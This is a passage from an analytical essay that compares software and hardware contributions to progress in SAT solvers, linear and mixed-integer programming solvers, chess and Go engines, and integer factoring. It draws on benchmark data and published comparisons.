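|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP (1997) | 7 | 15 | 795 |
| Chaff (2001) | 47 | 87 | 1,715 |
| BerkMin (2003) | 77 | 62 | 2,142 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 190 | 141 | 3,027 |
| Glucose (2011) | 191 | 165 | 3,214 |
| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | 237 | 181 | 3,570 |
| Kissat (2020) | 276 | 220 | 3,886 |
| Kissat-MAB (2021) | 284 | 223 | 3,953 |
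| SBVA-CaDiCaL (2023) | 272 | 285 | 3,906 |

Solvers kept improving. The solver developer Laurent Simon objected that the way organisers now select problems might favour new solvers. The Museum therefore included older problem sets, and newer solvers won on those too, though by widely varying margins. The 2022 winner solved 29 percent more of the 2011 problems than MiniSat 2008 did, and nearly two and a half times as many of the 2020 problems.

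Biere's group describe slow progress in most years, with a jump every three to five years. They associate one jump, around 2006, with the arrival of simplification before the search, but most of it seems to have come from the solver MiniSat itself. In their counts for the problems from 2022, BerkMin solved 77, MiniSat 2005 solved 135 without simplification, and MiniSat combined with the simplifier SatELite solved 148. On the problems from 2021, adding SatELite reduced MiniSat's total from 141 to 118.

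The size of a jump can depend on the problems used to measure it. The 2023 winner solved 53 more problems than the 2022 winner on the 2023 set, but 9 fewer on the 2022 set. It adds variables when doing so lets it replace a group of clauses with a smaller group, which helps on certain combinatorial puzzles. Competitors supply many of the problems, and Biere's group suspected that several teams had submitted puzzles that suited such techniques. The winner was based on CaDiCaL, whose 2019 version could already solve 256 of the problems in the 2023 set.

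Results on the anniversary set, the broadest of the sets, give the sceptics some support. The number of problems solved by the best solver rose from 865 in 1995 (POSIT, a DPLL solver) to 2,142 in 2003 (BerkMin), and by about 890 more by 2008. Gaining another 930 took until 2021, and neither the 2022 nor the 2023 winner beat the 2021 winner. However, these counts understate later progress because the remaining problems are the hard ones, and a solver could become ten times faster and still solve few of them.

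Biere and his co-authors conclude that they have disproved the view that there was "no major progress" in twenty years. They have, but they set out to test a slightly different claim. Kochemazov and colleagues, a group that includes Marques-Silva, accept that competition results show regular improvement. Solvers could have improved substantially through many moderate steps without any single advance on the scale of CDCL, and the Museum's figures fit that description well. Both groups have a stake in the question, and Biere's group acknowledge that they all either build competition solvers or help run the competition.

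A more practical disagreement is over who benefits from newer solvers. Many applications call a solver repeatedly on slightly altered versions of a problem and reuse what it learned earlier. Kochemazov and his co-authors adapted the runner-up of the 2020 competition for repeated calls and tested it with its recent improvements switched on and off. The original runner-up solved 980 of 1,550 competition problems, while the 2008 version of MiniSat solved 603. But on repeated calls, most of the recent improvements did not help. That may help explain why many developers of optimisation tools were still using MiniSat or Glucose.

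One such application is finding the variables that have the same value in every solution. Biere and colleagues cite a newer study in which CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin on this task. So recent gains do carry over to some repeated-call uses, but the benefit to users is probably smaller than competition scores suggest.

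## Linear and mixed-integer programming

Planning software became 43 million times faster in fifteen years, one of the most striking figures in the debate over software and hardware progress. Its users include airlines, power companies and sports schedulers.

### How the solvers work

In a linear program (LP), the goal and the conditions are all weighted sums. Grötschel (2024), in *Optimization and OR*, gives the example of a diet of potatoes and beans. In a slightly altered version, a shopper buys x bags of potatoes and y bags of beans at a price of 1 per bag, and wants to spend as little as possible:

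minimise x + y

2x + y ≥ 4 (protein)

x + 2y ≥ 4 (carbohydrates)

Neither amount can be negative. On a graph, the allowed combinations form a region with straight edges and corners at (4, 0), (4/3, 4/3) and (0, 4). If an LP of this kind has a best solution, there is one at a corner. Here the best solution is the middle corner, at a cost of 2⅔. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, starts at one corner and moves along the edges to better ones until no neighbouring corner is better. Barrier methods, the main alternative, approach the best solution through the interior of the region.

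If the shop sells only whole bags, the problem becomes a mixed-integer program (MIP), in which some or all of the variables must be whole numbers. Rounding 4/3 down to one bag of each leaves the shopper short of both nutrients, and rounding up to two of each costs 4, more than necessary.

A MIP solver first relaxes the problem by dropping the whole-number requirement, then solves the resulting LP. The result shows that no plan can cost less than 2⅔. Since x can't be 4/3, the solver then branches, solving one LP with x at most 1 and another with x at least 2. The first gives one bag of potatoes and two of beans, the second gives the reverse, and both cost 3. Larger problems need many more splits, which form a tree with an LP at every node. The solver can abandon a branch once its LP solution costs at least as much as the best whole-number plan found so far.

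Cutting planes reduce the need to branch. Adding the two nutritional conditions together gives 3x + 3y ≥ 8, so x + y must be at least 2⅔. But the number of bags must be whole, so x + y must be at least 3. This new condition removes the fractional corner without removing any whole-number plan. The cheapest corners are now the two plans that cost 3, so the solver doesn't have to branch.

Solvers also look for good plans by quick rules of thumb, such as rounding, because a good plan found early lets them abandon more branches. They also simplify the problem before they start. Bixby (2017), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, shows how much this can matter with an example in which x and y can be any whole numbers, positive or negative, and the solver has to make x + y as large as possible while keeping 2x + 2y at or below 1. Branching alone never finishes, because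 x can keep rising while y falls, and the LP keeps returning a total of ½. Dividing the condition by two and rounding down gives x + y ≤ 0, so the largest possible total is 0. A customer's model with a similar flaw had only 51 variables, but a solver examined 32 million nodes over 1.4 days without making any progress.

### The 43-million-fold speed-up

In 2010, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology used an example from Grötschel to argue that algorithms had improved even more than processors. With the computers and LP software of 1988, one production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve. In 2003 it took about a minute, which is 43 million times faster. The Council attributed a factor of roughly 1,000 to processors and roughly 43,000 to algorithms.

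The Computing Community Consortium's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011) quotes the computer scientist Edward Lazowska, who said that gains from algorithms made even the growth in chip performance "look trivial". He cited recent AI progress in language understanding, speech recognition and computer vision as evidence that this was also true of problems where progress is harder to measure.

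The 82-year figure is extrapolated from a shorter test. In November 2002, Robert Bixby, who co-founded the company that made the solver CPLEX, began running the solver's first version, from 1988, on a 2 GHz Pentium 4. The run took 29.8 days. On the same machine, the 1997 version took an hour and a half, and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, making it about 43,500 times as fast as the first through software alone. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, to allow for the slower computers of 1988, gives 82 years.

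The software factor was measured, while the hardware factor is a general allowance for processor speed. The model has 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, and a 1988 computer probably couldn't have held it in memory. Koch and colleagues mention that even in 1999, the largest LP that a test machine with 512 MB of memory could handle had about 1.7 million variables.

The gain came from programmers finding much better ways to carry out an existing algorithm, not from a new mathematical method. According to Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, the algorithm was Dantzig's simplex method, by then more than half a century old.

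The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from one model. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) gives results for a whole test set, on which CPLEX's LP software became 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004 while machines became 1,600 times faster. Software still improved more than hardware, but the software speedup on the famous model was thirteen times the average.

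Speedups on other models were far smaller. CO@Work's *Real Time Applications* (2009), a set of lecture slides, describes an LP for beef production with about 250,000 constraints, which the user had to solve again after each small change. The 1988 version of CPLEX took 4.4 seconds and version 9.0 took 0.7, a speedup of only about six times. Updating a known solution is easier than solving from scratch, so the two cases aren't strictly comparable. But depending on the example chosen, the progress of the same product could be presented as a factor of 6 or a factor of 43,500.

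### CPLEX from 1991 to 2007

Bixby ran successive versions of CPLEX, from 1.2 (1991) to 11.0 (2007), on 1,852 real MIPs. He took them from a library of 2,791 after removing duplicates, easy problems and a few whose LPs were too hard. Each version ran with its default settings and had 30,000 seconds per problem. He measured how much faster each version was than the one before and multiplied the gains, which gave a total speedup of 29,530 times. This is the source of another of Grötschel's figures, a roughly 30,000-fold improvement in MIP software.

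Koch and colleagues report that Andrea Lodi compared the first and last versions directly on 1,734 problems and found an average speed-up of 67.9 times, less than 1/400 of Bixby's figure.

Lodi used a geometric mean, the usual average for ratios, which can be multiplied across successive versions. If one version is on average 10 times faster than its predecessor on a set of problems, and the next is 10 times faster again on the same set, the total speedup is exactly 100 times. If Bixby also used a geometric mean, the two totals could differ this much only if he and Lodi averaged over different problems or treated unfinished runs differently.

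For example, version 2 of a solver might be 100 times faster than version 1 on problem A, which then becomes too easy to time. Version 3 might be 100 times faster than version 2 on problem B, which version 1 never finished. Multiplying the two speedups gives 10,000, although no one has observed a 10,000-fold speedup on any problem.

But the direct figure is probably too low. On the full set of 1,852 problems, version 1.2 solved 15.0 percent within the time limit and version 11.0 solved 67.1 percent. If an unfinished run counts as 30,000 seconds, the average leaves out much of the time the old version would have needed.

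Bixby continued the series with Gurobi, a solver from a company he co-founded in 2008, whose first version was about as fast as CPLEX 11.0. In 2015, he reported a 27.6-fold speedup from Gurobi 1.0 to 6.0. In 2017, he reported a 17.6-fold speedup between the same two versions, presumably because the tests had changed.

By 2017 he put the total speedup since 1991 at over 1.3 million-fold, or 1.8-fold a year. He told his audience that current software on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a current one. The 300-fold figure appears to be calculated rather than measured in a time-leap test, since current solvers don't run on such old computers. Any exaggeration in the chained total would therefore also affect it.

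### The 1998 release

One large step in the CPLEX series came in 1994 from a mature version of the dual simplex method, which can quickly update an LP's solution after a new condition is added. A larger one came in 1998 with CPLEX 6.5. According to Bixby (2020), it made the solver more than ten times faster and was the largest single improvement in the history of MIP software.

Most of the theory behind it was old. Ralph Gomory published a general method for generating cutting planes in the late 1950s, and researchers added many other kinds of cut in the 1970s and 1980s. But commercial solvers relied on branching until 1998. Bixby describes the solvers of the 1970s as good enough to hold back further progress. Most were also closed systems, so researchers couldn't easily build them into their own programs to test new ideas.

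Ed Rothberg and Zonghao Gu, who had recently joined the company, went through about thirty years of this unused work and implemented many of its ideas, along with new ones of their own. The new generation of solvers combined many kinds of cut with better simplification and a dozen rules of thumb for finding good plans. When Bixby and Rothberg later switched off one kind of cut at a time, removing Gomory's mixed-integer cuts, the oldest kind, hurt performance the most (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, 2026).

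On a supply-chain problem in Bixby's slides, CPLEX examined 489,870 nodes before it finished in 1997. In 2007, it added 215 cuts and examined 12 nodes. Faster hardware could not have reduced the number of nodes.

The tenfold gain from the 1998 release equals a little over four years of progress at the average rate of the other fifteen years. Over those years, the chained series rises by a factor of 2,953, or about 70 percent a year. Subtracting the time since the previous release makes the discontinuity even smaller, well below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate one.

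The jump in version 6.5 looks larger when compared with a slower trend. Koch and colleagues cite Achterberg and Wunderling's finding that CPLEX became 4.71 times faster on MIPs between 2002 and 2012, or about 17 percent a year. At that pace, a tenfold gain takes fifteen years. They also cite a test by Bixby and others that found a gain of about 12-fold from 1997 to 2002. If version 6.5 contributed a factor of ten, all the other releases in those five years combined contributed a factor of only about 1.2.

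The four-year estimate has the advantage of taking the step and the trend from the same kind of test. It also uses the earlier trend rather than the later one, as AI Impacts' method requires. But that trend includes the 1994 jump and probably overstates normal progress, so the 1998 release could well be a moderate discontinuity. It was certainly abrupt for users, because two people with a backlog of other people's ideas produced most of five years' progress in one release.

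### Progress from 2001 to 2020

The direct comparison by Koch and colleagues avoids chaining. For each problem, they compared the best time from any leading solver of around 2001 with the best time from any of around 2020, running them all on the same modern desktop. Software became 50 times faster for MIPs but only about 9 times faster for LPs. With the 20-fold gain from hardware, the total speedups are 1,000-fold for MIPs and 180-fold for LPs.

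These averages cover only the problems that both generations could solve within a day, which were 56 of the 60 LPs and 105 of the 339 MIPs. The comparison slightly favours the new generation because there were more new solvers to choose from and they could use eight cores at once.

Gains on individual MIPs vary widely. On one airline problem, the best new solver was no faster than the best old one. A separate test of selected problems compared old solvers on a Pentium III with new ones on the desktop, and the combined gain from software and hardware ranged from 33-fold to 43,725-fold. In the most extreme case, the number of nodes fell from 28,354 to 1.

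Koch and his co-authors see a typical sequence in the history of a mixed-integer program (MIP). Better algorithms almost always make an unsolvable problem solvable. Software and hardware improvements then both shorten the solving time until the problem counts as easy, and after that nearly all further gains come from hardware. The measured software gain therefore depends on which stage the chosen problems have reached.

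Converting the various totals into yearly rates makes them easier to compare:

| What improved | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines (Bixby) | 1988–2004 | 1,600× | 59% |
| LP software (Bixby) | 1988–2004 | 3,300× | 66% |
| MIP software, chained (Bixby) | 1991–2007 | 29,530× | 90% |
| MIP software, direct (Lodi) | 1991–2007 | 67.9× | 30% |
| MIP software, direct (Achterberg and Wunderling) | 2002–2012 | 4.71× | 17% |
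| Hardware (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 20× | 16% |
| LP software (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 9× | 12% |
| MIP software (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 50× | 22% |

Counting only direct comparisons removes most of the apparent slowdown in MIP software progress, from Bixby's 90 percent a year (nearly doubling every year) to the later 22 percent (doubling every three and a half years). The direct comparisons give rates of 30, 17 and 22 percent, but they treat unfinished runs differently, so I wouldn't read a trend into them. For a forecaster who wants a typical rate for MIP software, a figure nearer 20 or 30 percent a year is a better starting point than 90, though it doesn't reflect the full value of solving problems that were previously out of reach.

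The slowdown in LP software is harder to explain away, since the rate of improvement fell from 66 to 12 percent. Hardware improvement slowed over roughly the same period, from 59 to 16 percent, although the later figure is for old programs that couldn't use extra cores. Hanson suggests that faster machines let programmers try more ideas, which would explain why the two rates fell together. But the timing could also be a coincidence, if LP programmers had used up the best ideas.

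### Linear programming after 2004

Bixby said in talks in 2015 and 2017 that there had been "little progress since 2004" in LP algorithms. The ninefold gain that Koch and colleagues found is compatible with this, because their period starts earlier and they also saw little progress in theory. They credit better handling of sparse matrices, better simplification and barrier methods that use several cores. The best available method had often become faster even though no particular method had.

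Progress was more visible on very large problems. When researchers published an LP with 29 million variables in 2008, no solver could solve it. CPLEX solved it the next year in 139 days, and about a decade later modern software took 16.5 hours on a machine with 88 cores.

In the mid-1980s, after nearly forty years of work on the simplex method, people generally believed that LP software was finished and only the machines would get faster. Bixby calls this belief "totally wrong", since the 3,300-fold gain came afterwards. The gain was partly due to competition from the new barrier methods, which also revived interest in the simplex method.

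Graphics chips may now be ending the second lull, at least for some problems. Simplex and barrier methods are poorly suited to these chips because they spend much of their time solving systems of equations in which most coefficients are zero. As late as 2023, Gurobi's makers gave this as a reason for not using graphics chips.

Researchers got around the difficulty by switching to the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, which keeps a trial plan and assigns each condition a trial price. It raises the prices of conditions that the plan violates, adjusts the plan to the new prices, and repeats. Each step consists mainly of multiplications, which a graphics chip can do in parallel. Huang and colleagues report that cuPDLP-C, a 2024 solver of this type, has clear advantages over simplex and barrier methods on extremely large LPs, and that a related method beats traditional solvers on some other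 problems.

The answers are less precise, typically with a tolerance of about one part in ten thousand. That is good enough for many plans, but MIP solvers usually need an exact corner, from which the simplex method can quickly solve the next LP in the tree. The nodes of the tree also require different calculations, which makes them hard to run in parallel on a graphics chip. Huang and his co-authors therefore consider graphics chips much less promising for MIPs than for LPs. Bixby estimated that LP performance was the obstacle in only about 2 percent of MIPs, so faster LPs would solve only a small part of the problem.

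## Chess and Go engines

The record for chess programs goes back further than the record for SAT solvers, and it measures playing strength instead of running time. By 1957, a program could play a full game of chess on an IBM mainframe. Forty years later, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

### Search and evaluation

A chess engine looks ahead and evaluates the positions it reaches. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, so there are 400 possible sequences after one move each. If every turn offered 20 choices, looking six turns ahead would mean examining 64 million positions. An engine cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops at some point and estimates who is winning.

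*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how the free engine Stockfish made this estimate at the time. It took a weighted sum of features that experts had chosen, such as the pieces on each side, their freedom to move and the safety of the kings. Such a sum is misleading in the middle of an exchange. If White's queen has just taken a protected pawn, White appears to be a pawn ahead but is about to lose the queen. The engine therefore played out pending captures before it evaluated a position.

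The search assumes that both players choose their best moves, which lets the engine skip most of the tree. Suppose White's first option leads to an even position at worst. If the engine then finds that Black can answer the second option by winning a knight, it can reject that option without examining Black's other replies. This is called alpha-beta pruning, and it never changes the engine's choice. Other shortcuts are riskier. In null-move pruning, the engine lets a player skip a turn, and if that player is still far ahead, it assumes that a real move would be at least as good and looks no further.

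Grace cites a 1991 estimate that an engine has to be six times faster to look one turn further ahead. Without pruning, the factor would be 20 or more.

Each further turn of search adds less strength. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson played versions of his chess machine Belle against one another to isolate the effect of speed. Each extra turn added about 200 Elo points up to a rating of about 2,000, and fewer after that. Other engines also show the shrinking gains from doubling computation that hippke measured. In a 2013 test of Houdini 3, going from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added 303 points, while going from about 2 million to 4 million added 79. Part of the reason is that strong players draw so often that rating differences shrink.

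### Fifty points a year

Grace estimates that chess programs improved by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Her main source for the later years is the rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), whose members play programs against one another on standard computers. The top year-end rating on the list rose fairly smoothly from 1985 to 2007. For the earlier years she relies on rougher estimates, including one of about 40 points a year from 1960 to 1994.

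The SSDF occasionally moves to faster computers, so the trend in its ratings includes hardware progress. Grace thinks hardware accounts for about half of all progress, but her evidence is thin. She calculated from one set of ratings that doubling a processor's speed adds between 0 and 30 points, while chess programmers on internet forums usually said 60.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* fits a straight line to the SSDF ratings from 1984 to 2018 and finds no jump that put ratings ten or more years ahead of the trend. The largest jump, in 2008, put them about four years ahead. The trend rises 50 points a year, so ratings rose roughly 250 points between one year-end and the next, including the 50 expected for that year.

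In 2008 the engine Rybka 3 took the lead on the SSDF rating list, and the same year the SSDF moved some programs to a computer with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores. The average program on the list gained 120 points. Subtracting those points leaves about 130 for Rybka, which puts it less than two years ahead of the trend. The software jump was real, though, because two other rating lists that had kept their old hardware also show large jumps at about that time.

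Grace adds that nearly all the progress between 2006 and 2013 seems to have come in one jump. On one of the lists with fixed hardware, two new versions of Rybka raised the top rating sharply in 2006 and 2008, while twelve other changes of leader barely moved it. Overall, the best engine of 2013 was still 256 points stronger than the best of 2006 on the same number of processors, a gain of about 37 points a year from software alone. The long pauses and sudden gains in the yearly ratings would look like a steady trend to someone who checked only once a decade.

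### A world champion on a 1994 computer

Ratings show that software improved, but not how much computing power the improvement saved. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post, hippke found that to play at Kasparov's level, Stockfish 8, from 2016, needed only a 486 processor running at 100 MHz, which went on sale in 1994. In 1997, Deep Blue needed 480 special chess chips to reach that level.

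Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, while Stockfish 8 examines about 6,200 a second on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995. Most of Stockfish's strength on such a machine must therefore come from choosing and judging positions better.

hippke did not use a real 486. The experiment limited the number of positions Stockfish could search and used old benchmarks to match each limit to a processor. It also left the memory unchanged, which may be unrealistic for very old machines, and the dates could be off by up to two years. These errors are small next to the main result, that better software was worth two to three orders of magnitude of computation at most. The advantage shrinks on still older computers, where no program can do much.

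Christiano compared a later version of these results with Fritz, which won the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship. Software from 2016 could have cut the winner's computing costs by a factor of about 50, and modern hardware could have cut them by a factor of far more than 1,000. By this measure, hardware progress was several times as important as software progress. A factor of 50 over about twenty years is roughly 22 percent a year, the same rate Koch and colleagues found for MIP solvers.

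The comparison reverses if the target is modern strength, because no realistic amount of computing would bring the old programs up to it. To try to measure the gap, hippke ran Rebel 6.0, an engine rated 2,415 on a 1990s Pentium, against Stockfish on a modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the test could not show how far behind Rebel was.

Christiano thought the factor of 50 was the more relevant number for the speed of takeoff. A project in 1995 with an extra twenty years of progress in chess software could have matched the leader with a fiftieth of the computing power. Its advantage over Deep Blue would have been much larger.

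hippke got a closer match over a shorter period, finding that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needs about 32 times the computation to equal Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good desktop processor became only eight times faster in those years, which raised the old version's strength by 189 rating points. hippke divided this gain by the rating gap between the two versions, which is either 379 or 631 points depending on the test, and concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50 percent of the progress.

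That share is probably too high. The developers tested both versions on the same hardware, so the 631 points measure software alone, and the 189 points from hardware should be added to them. Hardware's share is then 23 percent. The smaller gap gives 33 percent, if it also reflects equal hardware. The games were very short, at 30 seconds or less, so the result may not hold at tournament speed.

### What a correlation with computing power can show

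In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They collected ratings and computing power for 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019, and similar data for Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. Computing power explained 49 to 94 percent of the variation in performance across the five fields, including 88 percent in chess and 49 percent in Go.

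These percentages measure how closely performance followed computing power, not how much of the gain hardware caused. If better software and faster hardware each added exactly 25 points every year, ratings would rise in step with computing power, and the calculation would attribute all 50 points to computing power. The authors answer that engineers in these fields have shown by experiment that more computing improves results, and that organisations would not otherwise pay so much for it. Both arguments establish that computing power matters, but neither separates its contribution from that of software improvements over the same years.

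Their estimate for chess also looks too high for a pure hardware effect, at least on modern machines. It is 73 points per doubling, while hippke found that Stockfish 8 gained only 14 points from twice the thinking time at modern speeds. The rest may well be software progress, which their correlation-based estimate includes.

### Go before AlphaGo

The methods that worked in chess failed in Go. After each player has made one move, about 130,000 positions are possible, and nobody found a good formula for judging them. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go.

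Go players measure differences in strength by handicap stones, which the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. According to Grace, Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Progress was uneven in an annual challenge against strong young players, where the handicap at which programs could win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and then stayed the same for three years.

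The main advance in Go programs before neural networks was Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006. The program plays many quick games from the current position to the end, with largely random moves, and spends more time on the moves that win most often, so it needs no formula for judging positions. Programs using this method soon reached the level of an advanced amateur on a small 9×9 board.

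Monte Carlo tree search required no training, only computation during the game. Doubling that computation added about 100 Elo points in the middle of the range, enough to win roughly 65 percent of games against the same program at half the speed. Yet the long-term trend in Go shows no clear break in 2006, when the method was introduced, and ratings from public servers after that year still rise by about a stone a year. Poor earlier data could hide a break, since programs seldom entered human tournaments and many of the ratings are guesses by people in the field.

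### AlphaGo

In 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional Go player without a handicap, defeating the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. The next year it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1. AlphaGo used neural networks to judge positions and suggest moves, and it learned at first from records of human games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, describes AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, as learning entirely from games against itself.

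The rating trend does seem to break in Go. Thompson and colleagues estimate that Go programs improved by an average of 84 Elo points a year. They rate AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, at 5,135, compared with 3,800 for the best human. AlphaGo's score against Lee suggests that it was about 240 points stronger than him in 2016, implying that Go programs gained at least 1,000 points in under two years. That is about ten years ahead of the trend, close to the threshold for a moderate discontinuity.

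This is a rough estimate. Five games are too few to measure AlphaGo's strength precisely, and if AlphaGo Zero's rating comes mainly from games against related programs, it is probably inflated. But the average of 84 points a year includes DeepMind's programs, so the earlier trend was presumably slower and the jump larger.

The inputs to Go programs also increased sharply. Most earlier programs came from one or two people or a university group. For its matches, AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors, 280 graphics chips and 48 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips built for neural networks. Thompson and his co-authors estimate that this was at least 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue, excluding training. The break in Go is therefore poor evidence that a new idea alone can produce such a leap.

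### AlphaZero

DeepMind then applied one program, AlphaZero, to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A tree search uses the probabilities to select which moves to explore, and uses the estimate to evaluate positions instead of playing games out at random.

The program starts with a random network and knows only the rules. After each game against itself, it adjusts the network to reduce this quantity for the positions that occurred:

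(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the result the network predicted. For each move, π is the probability the search gave it and p is the probability the network gave it. The first part penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search, which are usually better because the search has looked ahead. The improved network then guides a better search. The full formula also includes a term that keeps the network's weights small.

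Silver and colleagues played 100 games in each field. The last column converts the scores into rating differences.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | about 100 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | about 400 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 | about 70 |

AlphaZero's gain in chess was modest compared with the rating trend. In 2017 it led Stockfish, which had won a major engine championship in 2016, by 100 points. The trend of 50 points a year would account for half of that lead, so AlphaZero was about one year ahead of the trend. This estimate is uncertain because the two programs used different kinds of hardware and AlphaZero never appeared on a standard rating list. The same method gained four times as much in shogi, where programs had only recently begun to beat human champions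 and games are seldom drawn.

AlphaZero needed far more computing to train than to play. It used 5,000 TPUs to generate practice games and 64 newer ones to adjust the network, but only four to play the matches. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, by which point generating practice games had used about 20,000 TPU-hours. During play it examined 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so comparing search speeds alone would make it seem to need very little computing.

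### A small network inside Stockfish

Networks like AlphaZero's suit large modern machines. hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, a similar engine, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and larger networks might not run on such a computer.

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers kept the alpha-beta search but replaced the handcrafted formula with a small neural network that could run on ordinary processors. Programmers had first developed this kind of network for shogi. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that a typical move changes only some of the network's inputs, so the engine can update part of the calculation and reuse the rest. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reported that the new version searched half as many positions a second. It was still about 90 Elo points stronger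 in the developers' tests.

Computer Chess Index (2026) has tested successive versions on one desktop processor, which removes hardware progress from the ratings:

| Version | Released | 8-second games | 60-second games | 144-second games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | November 2016 | 3,032 | 3,279 | 3,309 |
| Stockfish 11 | January 2020 | 3,158 | 3,383 | 3,440 |
| Stockfish 12 | September 2020 | 3,326 | 3,488 | 3,530 |
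| Stockfish 15.1 | December 2022 | 3,488 | 3,596 | 3,611 |
| Stockfish 18 | January 2026 | 3,553 | 3,627 | 3,665 |

The times cover each player's whole game, apart from a small addition per move. Between versions 8 and 11, Stockfish gained 32 to 41 points a year. Version 12, the first release with the network, gained 90 to 168 points in under eight months. That put it 1.6 to 3.7 years ahead of the earlier trend, with the largest jump in the shortest games. In *SPCC*, a forum thread about a test that summer, one user guessed that the old version would need about three years to catch up.

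So the network caused a visible break in the trend, but one equal to well under ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Later improvements to the network may have mattered more. *SF wiki exploration* quotes Stockfish's documentation as saying that the handcrafted formula, which the developers deleted in August 2023, was about 250 points weaker than the network. If the network's initial advantage was about 90 points, most of the eventual gain came from three years of refining it.

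The developers trained the first networks on millions of positions that an engine had evaluated by searching ahead. They did not publish how much computing this took. For Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, they used hundreds of billions of positions, all of which a strong Leela network had rescored. On a rating list, the benefit of all that computing appears as better software.

### Ratings in 2026

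Stockfish 19 is up to 44 points stronger than version 18, which came out about seven months earlier. In tests by Pohl (2026), the engine's rating rose from 3,811 Celo (Pohl's term for computer Elo) in version 16 to 3,905 in version 19, or about 30 points a year since mid-2023. The highest rating any human has reached is 2,882, but the two scales aren't comparable because engine ratings have long since stopped being based on games against people.

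Chess engine ratings vary between lists, so only differences within one list are meaningful. Stockfish 18 is rated 3,665 in the longest games on the Computer Chess Index and 3,875 on Pohl's list. In Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, it is rated 4,093 on a list for a variant of chess that shuffles the starting position. The top five engines on that last list are within 21 points of one another, and one called Reckless is slightly ahead of Stockfish 18. Stockfish still leads in standard chess, and it beat Reckless in the final of a major championship to win its twelfth consecutive season title, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

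On the fixed machine, Stockfish gained only 10 to 21 rating points a year from version 15.1 to version 18, less than before it adopted the network. Draws probably explain part of the slowdown. Pohl starts his games from openings meant to prevent draws, but 63 percent still end in a draw.

Progress looks stronger when measured by the computing it saves. The developers of Stockfish 17, from 2024, say that it can analyse games at least six times as fast as version 14, from 2021, at roughly the same quality. That is a doubling about every 15 months, while the same upgrade added only 19 to 35 rating points a year. The 32-fold gain from version 3 to version 13 was a doubling about every 19 months. The two figures come from different tests, and one is the developers' own claim, but they give no sign that these savings have slowed, even as ratings level off.

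## Factoring large numbers

RSA, an encryption scheme from 1977, is secure only as long as nobody can split a large number into its two prime factors. In 1991 the company its inventors had founded published a list of such numbers and offered cash prizes for factoring them, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* recounts. Anyone can check an answer with one multiplication, so wrong answers can't distort the factoring record as they distorted the comparison of old SAT solvers. But the record lists the largest numbers anyone has factored, regardless of the hardware or time used.

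It also excludes numbers whose form makes them easier to factor. LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records*, a list kept at a French computer science laboratory, includes a 320-digit number that volunteers factored in 2012, but that number was one less than a power of two, which made it much easier to factor.

### Two squares with the same remainder

Trying every possible divisor of a 250-digit number could take 10¹²⁵ divisions. Modern methods instead look for two numbers, x and y, whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by n, the number to be factored. Then n divides x² − y², which equals (x − y)(x + y). If n is the product of two primes and divides neither bracket, one prime divides x − y and the other divides x + y. Euclid's procedure for finding the greatest common divisor, applied to n and x − y, then gives a factor almost instantly.

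Take n = 1,649, whose square root is a little under 41. The next few squares leave these remainders:

- 41² leaves 32, which is 2⁵.
- 42² leaves 115, which is 5 × 23.
- 43² leaves 200, which is 2³ × 5².

None of the remainders is a square, but 32 × 200 is 6,400, or 80². So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by 1,649. Since 41 × 43 is 1,763, x − y is 1,763 − 80, or 1,683. The greatest common divisor of 1,683 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

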